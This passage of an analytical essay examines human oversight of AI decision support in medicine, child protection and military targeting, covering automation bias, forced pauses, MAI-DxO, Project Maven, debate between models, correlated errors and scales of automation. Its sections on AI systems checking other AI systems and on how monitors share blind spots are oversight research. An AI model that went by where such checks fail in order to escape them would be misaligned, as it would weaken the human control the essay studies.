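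Forcing had two drawbacks besides taking more time. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an organisation that chooses software by user satisfaction will tend to reject them. The designs also gave the most help to people with a high "need for cognition", psychologists' term for enjoying effortful thought. Shaw and Nave found that people who scored high on this measure, or on a short intelligence test, were better at resisting the chatbot's errors, while people who trusted AI more were worse. Forcing therefore gives the least help to the operators most likely to need it. Later research has not removed the trade-off. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can add to mental load and worsen performance.

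A more selective approach interrupts people only when the advice is doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

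The trial report describes the lights as a way to preserve clinical judgment. They may have done so if a red light led physicians to work through the case themselves. Or physicians may have trusted the lights instead of the recommendation, which would improve their scores just as well until a light was wrong. To find out which happened, researchers would have to show a green light next to a planted error and count how many physicians still caught it.

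The simplest device is delay. A compulsory wait of 30 seconds adds 50 minutes to every hundred recommendations. Amoroso and colleagues propose slowing people down when they make high-stakes judgments, or flagging situations in which they are likely to rely on the software too much. Confining the wait to high-stakes judgments would add less time, but under inherent scarcity there may not be time even for that. An organisation facing induced scarcity can make time for the wait if it accepts fewer decisions. If superiors had gone on counting approvals, a forced pause would have done little for the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name, because the officer could have used it to open the next file.

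## Whether human reasoning helps when the system is more accurate

Forced pauses and similar remedies are meant to improve decisions by making operators reason for themselves, but they may not do so when the system is much more accurate than the operator. A physician who thinks hard about every recommendation will reject some correct ones, and as the software improves, a growing share of the physician's rejections will be mistakes.

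The reviewer with other sources in the earlier worked example caught 70% of wrong recommendations and rejected 5% of right ones, which reduced the total number of mistakes when the system was wrong one time in ten. Suppose the system improves and the reviewer stays the same. For every 1,000 recommendations, counting wrong approvals and wrong rejections alike:

| Wrong recommendations | Mistakes by the system alone | Mistakes with the reviewer |
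|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | about 63 |
| 10 | 10 | about 53 |

Once the system's error rate falls below about 6.7%, the reviewer does more harm than good. The reviewer still meets Goldman's condition, because they are still more likely to approve a right recommendation than a wrong one. But at a 1% error rate, 1,000 recommendations include 990 right ones that the reviewer might reject by mistake and only 10 wrong ones to catch. To break even, the reviewer's catch rate would have to be 99 times their false rejection rate. For the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the catch rate was at best about 16 times the false rejection rate.

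Training operators to reason independently, and funding the practice that maintains their skills, may therefore lead to worse decisions.

### People and AI deciding together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone.

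The average includes both gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%.

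Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This makes sense because overriding the system improves accuracy only if the operator is right more often than the system in the cases they override. An operator who is less accurate overall can still meet this condition by overriding rarely, and only when they are more likely than the system to be right. The people judging hotel reviews evidently could not identify those cases.

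The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so nearly all of them tested older AI. Later experiments with language models have mostly found similar results. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians work with a system that compared its assessment with theirs and pointed out disagreements. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their opinion before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The AI alone scored 90%. Better software for collaboration brought the clinicians closer to the AI's level, but there is no sign that they exceeded it.

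Such experiments usually give the person and the AI the same information. They are good evidence against asking operators to work through the system's inputs themselves when the system reasons better, but they provide much less evidence about operators who can get facts the system lacks.

### MAI-DxO and the simulated patient

In October 2026 *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Unlike in most earlier comparisons, the AI or physician had to ask for the facts of the case rather than receive them at the start.

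*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, which turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. One begins with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding near a tonsil, and has not improved with antibiotics. The participant can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the participant asks for it specifically. If the participant orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper generates a made-up result that fits the rest of the case. Another model, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct.

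MAI-DxO uses a single language model to simulate a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs, and one checks the others' work for consistency.

The figures from the 2026 study appear in 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
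|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On cases from American emergency admissions, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

Access to textbooks and internet search raised the physicians' score on the journal cases by 14 points, so part of their difficulty was remembering information, but most of the gap between them and the system remained. These physicians were generalists working alone. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, notes that cases this hard normally go to specialists or teams, whom the study did not test. Сизов also reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that Microsoft's arrangement of roles added a further gain.

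A simulated case is a fair test of whether someone can choose good questions and draw the right conclusion from true answers, but a poor test of what happens when the answers are false. The Gatekeeper works from a file that includes the correct diagnosis, and even its invented findings are meant to agree with that file. A real patient may forget to mention a drug, and a laboratory may mix up two blood samples. Shared-input errors hardly occur in the simulation, so it cannot measure how many a physician would catch by looking at the patient.

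The selection of cases also matters, because medical journals publish instructive cases, whereas many people who see a doctor have nothing serious. A system could do very well on the journal's cases and still order needless biopsies for healthy people. Some of the older cases may also have been in the models' training data. Nori and colleagues therefore held back 56 cases from 2024 and 2025, many of which appeared after the models' training ended, but this precaution may not work for newer models. The simulation also did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

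The system's advantage may persist outside simulations, so it would be unwise to defend human review by hoping it won't. Another study in *Science*, by Brodeur and colleagues, used the records of real emergency patients. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1, by now an old model, identified the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of early cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two experienced physicians using the same records. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) advises clinicians to treat such models as adjuncts until researchers have tested them prospectively, on patients whose outcomes are not yet known. That is sensible advice about when to adopt the software, but it doesn't show that a physician's review improves the answer.

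The comparison between MAI-DxO and physicians doesn't show that physician review makes the system's diagnoses worse, either. To test this, researchers would have to give physicians MAI-DxO's diagnoses and record which ones they rejected. A generalist who is right in only 36% of the journal's cases might still notice that the system has overlooked a pregnancy.

### Rare errors and unfamiliar conditions

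Average accuracy gives every error the same weight. In Nori and colleagues' scoring, a diagnosis that gets the general type of disease right but the cause wrong receives a 3, and one that would probably lead to harmful care receives a 1, but both count as incorrect. A system that makes fewer errors than a physician could therefore do more harm if more of its errors led to harmful care.

The reviewer in the last row of the first table prevents 7 wrong approvals and causes about 50 wrong rejections. The review is still worth having if approving a bad recommendation does more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That difference in harm is more plausible for a decision to bomb a fixed building than for a cancer diagnosis, because rejecting a correct diagnosis may delay treatment for months.

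The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches grave errors as readily as trivial ones. Radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study gave less weight to the AI's flags on urgent findings, which is slight evidence that people make more effort when the stakes are high. But grave errors can also be hard to catch. People also make rare, grave errors of their own, including when they override a machine that was right. Anyone who uses this argument for human review needs to know how often reviewers catch serious errors in particular.

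An organisation can also reduce the harm from wrong rejections if an operator's objection sends the case to a colleague or prompts another test, rather than settling the case by itself. Most of the 50 mistaken objections would then cause some delay but leave the right decision in place.

The other common reply is that the system may be less accurate in use than it was in testing. Accuracy is measured on a particular task under particular conditions, and it can change a great deal when either changes. According to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), Rao and colleagues found that language models gave accurate final diagnoses but did worse at listing the diagnoses a doctor should consider. A hospital that had seen only the results for final diagnoses might use the software too early in a case.

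Project Maven's first models are a more extreme example. According to Katrina Manson's book on the project, they detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. A person watching the video could clearly help in those conditions. The most useful thing an operator knows may be that the current case is unlike the ones in which the system proved accurate. Recognizing this takes much less expertise than doing the system's work, and it gives the operator no reason to interfere in familiar cases, where the system may well be better.

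### Maven in Somalia

Manson's book also describes a vehicle that human observers missed but Maven's software detected near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept and Airwars, reports that the three were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

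The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander's decision depended on who was in it. More accurate vehicle detection doesn't answer that question. If anything, people have to answer it more often, because they have more vehicles to assess.

Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians or made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures for strikes that Airwars attributes to American forces. The deaths are minimum counts:

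| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but much of the increase accompanied a rise in the number of strikes. At the earlier rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher rate per strike.

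Neither increase can be confidently attributed to Maven. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The military no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes. These changes alone could explain both increases. Maven may even have prevented some deaths, but fewer than the looser rules caused. The increase in strikes does fit Maven's purpose, which included finding more targets faster.

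A better analysis would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, but outsiders cannot make that comparison. According to the Airwars version of *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven assisted remains classified. The military may be unable to make the comparison either. When Airwars asked US Central Command about a strike that killed a man named Abdul-Rahman, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played a part, but later said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of 85 that an official had described as using AI.

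Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". That may be right, but nobody can confirm it from records that omit where the military used the software. The same gap weakens the argument against human review, at least in targeting. That argument assumes the system decides better than people do, and the public has no measurement of the targeting decisions.

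### Reasons for control other than accuracy

Reducing mistakes is only one reason to want a person in control. People may also want someone to answer for the outcome, or may think it degrading for a machine to decide whether a person dies. Those subject to a decision may want to understand and challenge it. Institutions sometimes want a visible human mainly because it makes the public trust the institution more. These reasons can still hold when the machine is more accurate, but not all of them require an operator who can reason independently.

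Responsibility doesn't always require independent human reasoning. The law could make a hospital liable for whatever its software recommends, as manufacturers are liable for defective goods, and the hospital would then owe compensation even if nobody on the ward understood the software. But a hospital can fairly hold a physician responsible only if it leaves the physician enough knowledge and time to decide otherwise. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame for a machine they could barely control.

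Dignity seems to require more reasoning. If it is wrong for a machine to condemn someone, an officer's signature after 20 seconds doesn't seem to fix this, because nobody has considered the person. The officer would have to think about this particular man and the chance that he is the wrong one. A right to contest a decision also requires reasoning, because a defendant who challenges a risk score needs a judge who can understand the objection and might change the sentence because of it. Public trust, by contrast, may require only the appearance of control, as long as the public believes the control is real.

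None of these reasons has unlimited weight. If software would diagnose 83 patients in 100 correctly and a physician 36, few patients would accept the lower accuracy to have a human make the diagnosis. They might reasonably want a physician to explain the diagnosis and discuss treatment, because the choice of treatment also depends on what they value. In criminal sentencing, or in a decision to kill, more people would accept some loss of accuracy to have a person consider the case. How much loss to accept is a moral and political question. An organisation that gives dignity or responsibility as its reason for human review should at least say how many additional mistakes it would accept, and should not assume that the review also makes its decisions more accurate.

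### Setting limits beforehand

If people interfere too much in individual cases, they might do better to decide in advance which cases the system may handle. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, the philosopher Wood (2026) defends this kind of control for weapons that nobody supervises after launch, arguing that they can be under meaningful human control as long as the people who deploy them understand them well enough to limit what they will do.

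Wood's main example is a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and vibration in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A careful commander would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still deployed. The commander can also limit its range, switch off a sensor that works badly in the terrain, or upload a list of markings that identify what it must not attack. Each limit rules out a set of possible outcomes. Wood, borrowing terms from Sean Welsh, says people have to be in the "policy loop", where they set the rules, but can be absent from the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out.

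Some risk remains, but Wood replies that this is true of any weapon. Soldiers who throw a grenade through a window cannot be sure who is inside, and wind can blow a bullet off course, yet we don't say that soldiers have no control over their grenades or rifles. People never control all the consequences of what they set in motion. Wood assumes that those in charge are trying to obey the law, and excludes weapons that keep learning after deployment.

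Wood is much less favourable to decision support. A weapon is "will-extending" when someone has already decided what to destroy and uses the weapon to do it. Decision support systems are typically "will-offloading", because the machine makes a recommendation first and this influences the person's judgment. In Wood's view, people who merely defer to the machine are no longer acting as moral agents, even though they make every final choice. On this view, an unsupervised weapon can be under better human control than software that only gives advice.

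The ranking is plausible for Wood's own examples. A commander who studies the ground and chooses the hour has thought more than the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name. But the difference depends more on how people use a machine than on what kind of machine it is, and Wood accepts that training and design can make decision support less prone to offloading. Weapons can also carry out offloaded decisions. Wood imagines a combatant who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14. If the combatant chose D-14 because a decision support system ranked it first, the weapon faithfully carries out a decision that the combatant had already offloaded to that system.

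Wood's notion of control is also less demanding than the one that matters for decision support. Wood says that someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air has meaningful control of the rifle and exercises it with gross negligence. This definition doesn't help an organisation that wants control to improve decisions, because someone can have control in this sense and still make very bad decisions, though it may be a good way to settle who is guilty.

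Still, setting limits beforehand is a good way to deal with a reviewer who rejects too much. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 recommendations are routine and contain 20 errors, while the other 200 are unusual and contain 80. If the reviewer with the 70% catch rate and 5% false rejection rate checks everything, 75 mistakes remain, as before. If the system handles the routine cases alone and the reviewer checks only the unusual ones, 20 mistakes remain among the routine cases and 30 among the unusual ones, or 50 in all. The reviewer is equally skilled in both arrangements, so the improvement comes from whoever decided which cases were routine and which were unusual.

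Drawing that line takes considerable knowledge. Wood's commander has to know which objects the weapon confuses, how its sensors behave in soft ground or fog, and what else is likely to be in the area at that hour. The commander needs another source for the last of these, because the weapon would classify a bulldozer as a tank. Similarly, a hospital that lets software set routine drug doses would need someone who knows that failing kidneys change the dose and that the electronic record sometimes omits them. People still have to perform all four operations, but they do so for a whole class of cases, with time to think and to ask others.

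Setting rules in advance works badly when the decisive fact is specific to one case. A commander can foresee that no farmers will be in the fields at two in the morning, but someone setting rules for a whole city cannot know which flat a militant's sister will be visiting that night. A rule can prohibit using the system for residential buildings, but if the organisation wants to use it there, somebody has to find out who is inside. Rules also go out of date, as the database entry for Minab did.

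### A second AI as the check

Software can also do the checking. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target, and such software doesn't get tired or fear superiors. If another system can check the first one independently, the operator may not need to.

A second system, like a human reviewer, should be judged by whether it would repeat the first system's error. If the new function only rereads the same database entry, it may detect that the entry is old or contradicts itself, but it would not find a school that the entry omits. Its value therefore depends heavily on which other records it can open, such as the analyst's note from 2019 or public maps.

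Two systems with different data can still fail on the same cases if they reason alike, as language models often do. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of benchmarks, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A hospital that buys a second model from another supplier therefore gets less independence than it might expect.

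A check by a similar system can still help. In MAI-DxO, the same model that proposes the leading diagnosis also plays a critic that argues against it. Nori and colleagues found that their arrangement of roles raised the accuracy of various models by 11 percentage points on average. The arrangement included several features besides the critic, so the critic's own contribution is unknown. Models can evidently correct some of their errors when prompted to look again, but they are unlikely to correct a false belief about a disease this way.

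Wood's tank-hunting weapon shows that different data may not be enough either. Wood suggests giving each sensor its own program and the power to block an attack. A fault in the radar would not affect the microphones, so one sensor can block an attack when another malfunctions. But the radar, microphone and vibration sensor may all mistake a bulldozer for a tank, because it is large, loud and heavy. A camera might stop the attack, since a bulldozer looks different from a tank. Adding vetoes also blocks more attacks on real tanks. If three sensors each wrongly block 5% of these attacks, independently of one another, together they block about 14%.

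In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a person who knows less than they do, hoping that it would be easier to expose a lie than to defend one. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had pairs of language models argue for opposing answers to questions about a story. The human judges could not read the story, but could see which of the debaters' quotations came from it. They chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no debate.

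This result is encouraging for operators with little expertise, and debate has done well in other settings too. Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate more accurately after a debate than after advice from a single AI. The benefit may come from debaters giving the judge information it lacks. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges, debate helped more than letting the judge answer alone if the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but had mixed effects if everyone had the same information.

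Khan and colleagues' judges also had a check on quotations that neither debater could falsify. In terms of the four operations, the debaters told the judges what to look for, and the check let them acquire a few facts independently. If the story itself had contained the error, both debaters would have quoted it accurately and the check would not have exposed it. At Minab, two systems arguing from the old database entry could have disagreed about what kind of military building it was without revealing that the entry was out of date.

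The experimenters also guaranteed disagreement by assigning opposing sides, one of which was always right. In a hospital, two systems may agree on the same wrong diagnosis, and if one is instructed to object, its objection may miss the real problem. When the systems disagree, the physician has to decide which to trust, like Goldman's layperson faced with two experts. Some knowledge of the subject helps, but it may be enough to know where each system got its information and which of the two disputed facts someone can check.

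## Why retained capacity is a matter of degree

A physician who must choose between two disagreeing systems still needs them but doesn't depend on them completely. The nurse in San Francisco was in much the same position. The Stanford essay's idea of a spectrum fits such people, but a single scale can't cover all four operations.

Retained capacity is a rate over a thousand recommendations, though it can look all or nothing on a single one, where the physician either asks about the patient's kidneys or does not. Without the system, a physician may be able to get some of the decisive facts in time, but not all of them. The same physician may remember the usual doses of forty drugs but not of the other two hundred, recall a warning on most mornings but on few nights, and manage a two-step inference but not a five-step one.

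An operator can be much better at some of the steps needed to catch an error than at others, and an average success rate doesn't show this. Suppose catching a certain kind of error requires four steps: finding a fact outside the system, knowing the rule that makes it matter, recalling the rule in time and drawing the conclusion. If an operator succeeds at each step 70% of the time, independently of the others, they catch about 24% of such errors (0.7⁴). An operator who succeeds 90% of the time at three steps and 10% of the time at the fourth has the same average but catches only about 7%. Raising the weak step from 10% to 20% would double that figure, while raising one of the others from 90% to 100% would add less than a percentage point.

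In practice, the operations are not independent, and an operator can catch many errors with fewer than four of them. For example, someone who can see the panda in a photograph doesn't need an outside source to know that a different label is wrong. The value of each operation therefore depends on which errors the system makes.

### Two caseworkers in the loop

Ruth and Daniel are fictional caseworkers at a child-protection agency. Software reads the agency's records, gives each reported family a risk score and recommends whether to investigate, and the caseworker then decides.

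| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | Visits families and telephones schools and doctors | Reads only the file that the software has read |
| Storing | Remembers many local families, knows little about the score | Knows which records raise the score, has met none of the families |
| Retrieving | Recalls a family's history on seeing the name | Recalls the software's usual faults on seeing an odd score |
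| Manipulating | Weighs conflicting accounts well, struggles with figures | Can rework a score by hand in a few minutes |

If a clerk has merged the files of two families with the same surname, Ruth may notice because she knows this family has no baby, but Daniel reads the merged file and finds nothing wrong. If the software has counted one hospital visit three times because three agencies reported it, Daniel is likely to notice, but Ruth knows the child did go to hospital, so a high score seems reasonable to her.

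Suppose Ruth catches 70% of the errors caused by bad information and 20% of those caused by bad processing, while Daniel catches 5% and 75% respectively. If bad information causes 80 of 100 wrong recommendations and bad processing causes the other 20, Ruth catches 60 and Daniel catches 19. If bad information causes only 20 and bad processing causes 80, Ruth catches 30 and Daniel catches 61.

Ruth and Daniel are both "humans in the loop". According to *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, this label suggests that the degree of human control is clear. The guide applies it to systems that require human input at every stage, which Ruth and Daniel both provide. ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* criticizes "in-the-loop" because it could even mean programming a weapon for a mission. The label means that someone has a place in the procedure, and it would still apply if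 the agency replaced Ruth with Daniel.

### What the existing scales measure

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked automation in ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the person. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), designers had usually assigned each task either to the person or to the machine, and the middle levels appealed partly because they might keep operators involved.

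*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. Hospital software might automatically collect every test result and point out trends, but suggest no treatment and leave a nurse to operate the infusion pump. The model was meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

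This scale matches the four operations most closely. Its first stage corresponds to acquiring, and the next two to manipulating. It has no stage for long-term memory, so it largely omits storing and retrieving. It also measures the machine's share of the work rather than the person's ability. Petrov's warning system had automated the detection and analysis of launches almost completely, but he could still reason about its reports.

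The machine's share of the work affects how well people cope without it. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved performance while the automation worked and worsened performance when it failed. The harm was most likely once the machine moved beyond analysing information to choosing actions. A high level of automation is therefore a reason to suspect that an operator has lost capacity, but confirming the loss requires testing the operator.

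Noel Sharkey, chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, was more interested in whether people think before they attack. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted the engineers' research into five levels and judged each one:

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
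| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

The verdicts rest on the difference between slow deliberation and fast, automatic reasoning, which Kahneman observed tends to ignore missing evidence. Sharkey gives the example of a man firing a rifle, who looks like an enemy, though a quick look around might show that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. Sharkey argues against level 3 by citing Mary Cummings's experiment with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators in the experiment became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation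 was wrong. Sharkey's case against level 4 cites the American Patriot batteries that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in Iraq, killing three airmen.

Most decision support falls at level 2 or 3, and the evidence for ranking one above the other is mixed. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists were far more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list than one shown by itself. Sharkey partly anticipated this by warning that people may take the first item on a ranked list. Level 3 covers both the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name and a hypothetical officer who spends two hours and calls an informant. Sharkey separately requires enough time to deliberate and full awareness of the target area, which would distinguish the two officers. But an officer could get that awareness entirely from the system's screen, and neither the levels nor the conditions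 cover what the officer must remember.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay that the US National Defense University published, give a newer five-level table:

| Level | What the system does | Effect on the person's thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Keeps analytical control |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, shapes courses of action | Sees the problem as the system frames it |
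| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Engages less deeply |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within set missions | Defers because the system seems reliable |
| 5. High autonomy | Directs itself in complex environments | Has no part at the moment of action |

The column on thinking is a useful addition because it accounts for how the system's role changes the person. But it assigns one effect to each level, and people at the same level can differ greatly. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study received only level 1 assistance, in the form of flags on an X-ray, and the flags still shifted their judgments. At level 1, the table requires operators to validate the system's output but doesn't specify what they should compare it with. The table therefore covers manipulating and largely omits the other three operations.

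Annett and Giordano also propose adjusting the level to the mission, with more human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. A commander can change the software's level in a moment, but the staff's abilities change more slowly. Officers who have worked at level 2 for a year may be unable to do what level 1 requires.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, departs furthest from grading machines. Bode defines agency as the ability to make choices and act, and argues that when people work with AI, agency emerges from their interaction rather than belonging to either side alone. Ways of working can then be placed on a spectrum from human agency to machine agency. A headquarters might be near the machine end when it sorts sensor data and near the human end when it nominates targets. Bode considers greater machine agency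 less worrying in the first task than in the second.

This spectrum can describe a whole organisation and how it changes, which the other scales do poorly, but it has no units and doesn't separate any of the four operations. Because it is a single line, a team in which the officer and the software both contribute a lot would sit at the same point as a team in which neither does. Bode might object to testing an officer without the software, since the officer never works that way. As with Otto's notebook, the answer is that when the software is wrong, the officer has to contribute something it did not supply.

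A scale from workplace design comes closer to grading the operator. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, ranks interventions by the mental effort they take. If software warns that a factory pump is about to fail, the operator can reject the warning. With more effort, the operator can raise the pressure threshold for this case, or check whether the higher threshold would have missed earlier failures. Only someone who understands the pump can do that check well. But effort does not measure accuracy, since a one-click rejection may be right. The ranking also mainly concerns manipulating the system, and it does not grade what the operator knows or remembers.

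| Scale | What it grades | Operations it covers | Operations it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | The machine's share of each stage of the work | Acquiring, manipulating | Storing, retrieving |
| Sharkey | The person's part in choosing a target | Acquiring, manipulating | Storing, retrieving |
| Annett and Giordano | The system's autonomy and its expected effect on thinking | Manipulating | Acquiring, storing, retrieving |
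| Bode | The balance of human and machine agency | None separately | All four as separate capacities |
| Herrmann | The mental effort of an intervention | Manipulating | Acquiring, storing, retrieving |

None of the scales grades memory, probably because they describe how people and machines divide tasks, and people rarely assign remembering as a task. Yet the overdose in San Francisco and the strike on Minab both involved facts that someone had known or recorded but that did not come up when needed.

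### Comparing people with different strengths

Ruth and Daniel are hard to rank on a single scale of retained capacity. Asking which of them has more is like asking whether a good swimmer is fitter than a good climber. One objection is that if this question has no answer, it is misleading to talk about degrees.

Some caseworkers can be ranked by capacity. A third caseworker who can do everything Ruth can, and who also understands the score, has more capacity than Ruth by any measure. Neither Ruth nor Daniel has more capacity in general, but the agency can rank them for a particular use once it knows which errors its software makes and how often each caseworker rejects good recommendations. The objection therefore shows that capacity can't be measured on a single line from human to machine, but capacity within each operation is still a matter of degree.

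Engineers have had a similar argument about stages and levels of automation. David Kaber questioned how useful they are to designers, and Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could meet some of the concerns. An agency also has to choose between a simple and a detailed assessment of each caseworker. A single grade is easy to use but hides what Ruth and Daniel can each do, while a full profile takes more work to produce and read.

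### Gradual erosion

If control comes in degrees, people can also lose it in steps too small to object to. Suppose an organisation allows ten minutes for each review and cuts the current time by a tenth every quarter. After eight years a review takes about 20 seconds, although no single cut has exceeded a minute. At each step a manager could truthfully say that the change was minor and that the previous one had caused no visible harm.

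*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, traces a longer decline of this kind, from the statistical methods of the Vietnam War to present-day AI. It warns that relying too much on computation may displace the judgment needed to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and may make that harm seem normal. Bode describes how this could happen unintentionally. Where no rule exists, people learn what is appropriate from what their colleagues do, so a practice can become acceptable because it is common.

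A yes-or-no label would not prevent this decline, because a human is still in the loop after eight years of cuts. Measuring the degree of retained capacity at least makes the decline visible, and Bode proposes that militaries map their practices over time for this reason. They would have to compare each result with a fixed starting point, because comparing it with the previous quarter would only show a drop of a tenth each time.

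The worry is still partly justified, because a manager under pressure has more room to bargain over a scale with many acceptable values than over a flat prohibition. Tracking the decline in retained capacity will not stop it unless someone has set a minimum in advance.

### Bright lines

Advocates of bright lines want a rule that is easy to state and enforce. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let its language models be used in fully autonomous weapons, which escalated a dispute with the US Department of Defense. This line is relatively clear, but Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) objects that it seems to make the mere presence of a human the central safeguard. It permits all decision support, including the reported routine of 20 seconds per name.

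Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) proposes a moratorium that would last until, among other things, the speed and scale of military systems stay within their users' cognitive capacities and life-and-death decisions are no longer automated in practice. A military either observes a moratorium or does not, but the conditions for ending this one are matters of degree, because somebody would have to decide how many recommendations an hour a person can really consider.

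Even the line between advice and decision is hard to draw. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) compares a guided torpedo, which carries out a decision that people have already made, with a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a type of ship by its sound, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The paper finds no clearly definable boundary between carrying out a moral decision and making one. Decision support software can similarly list case files alphabetically, rank them by urgency or show only the top ten. When it shows only the top ten, it has made a decision about every file it leaves out.

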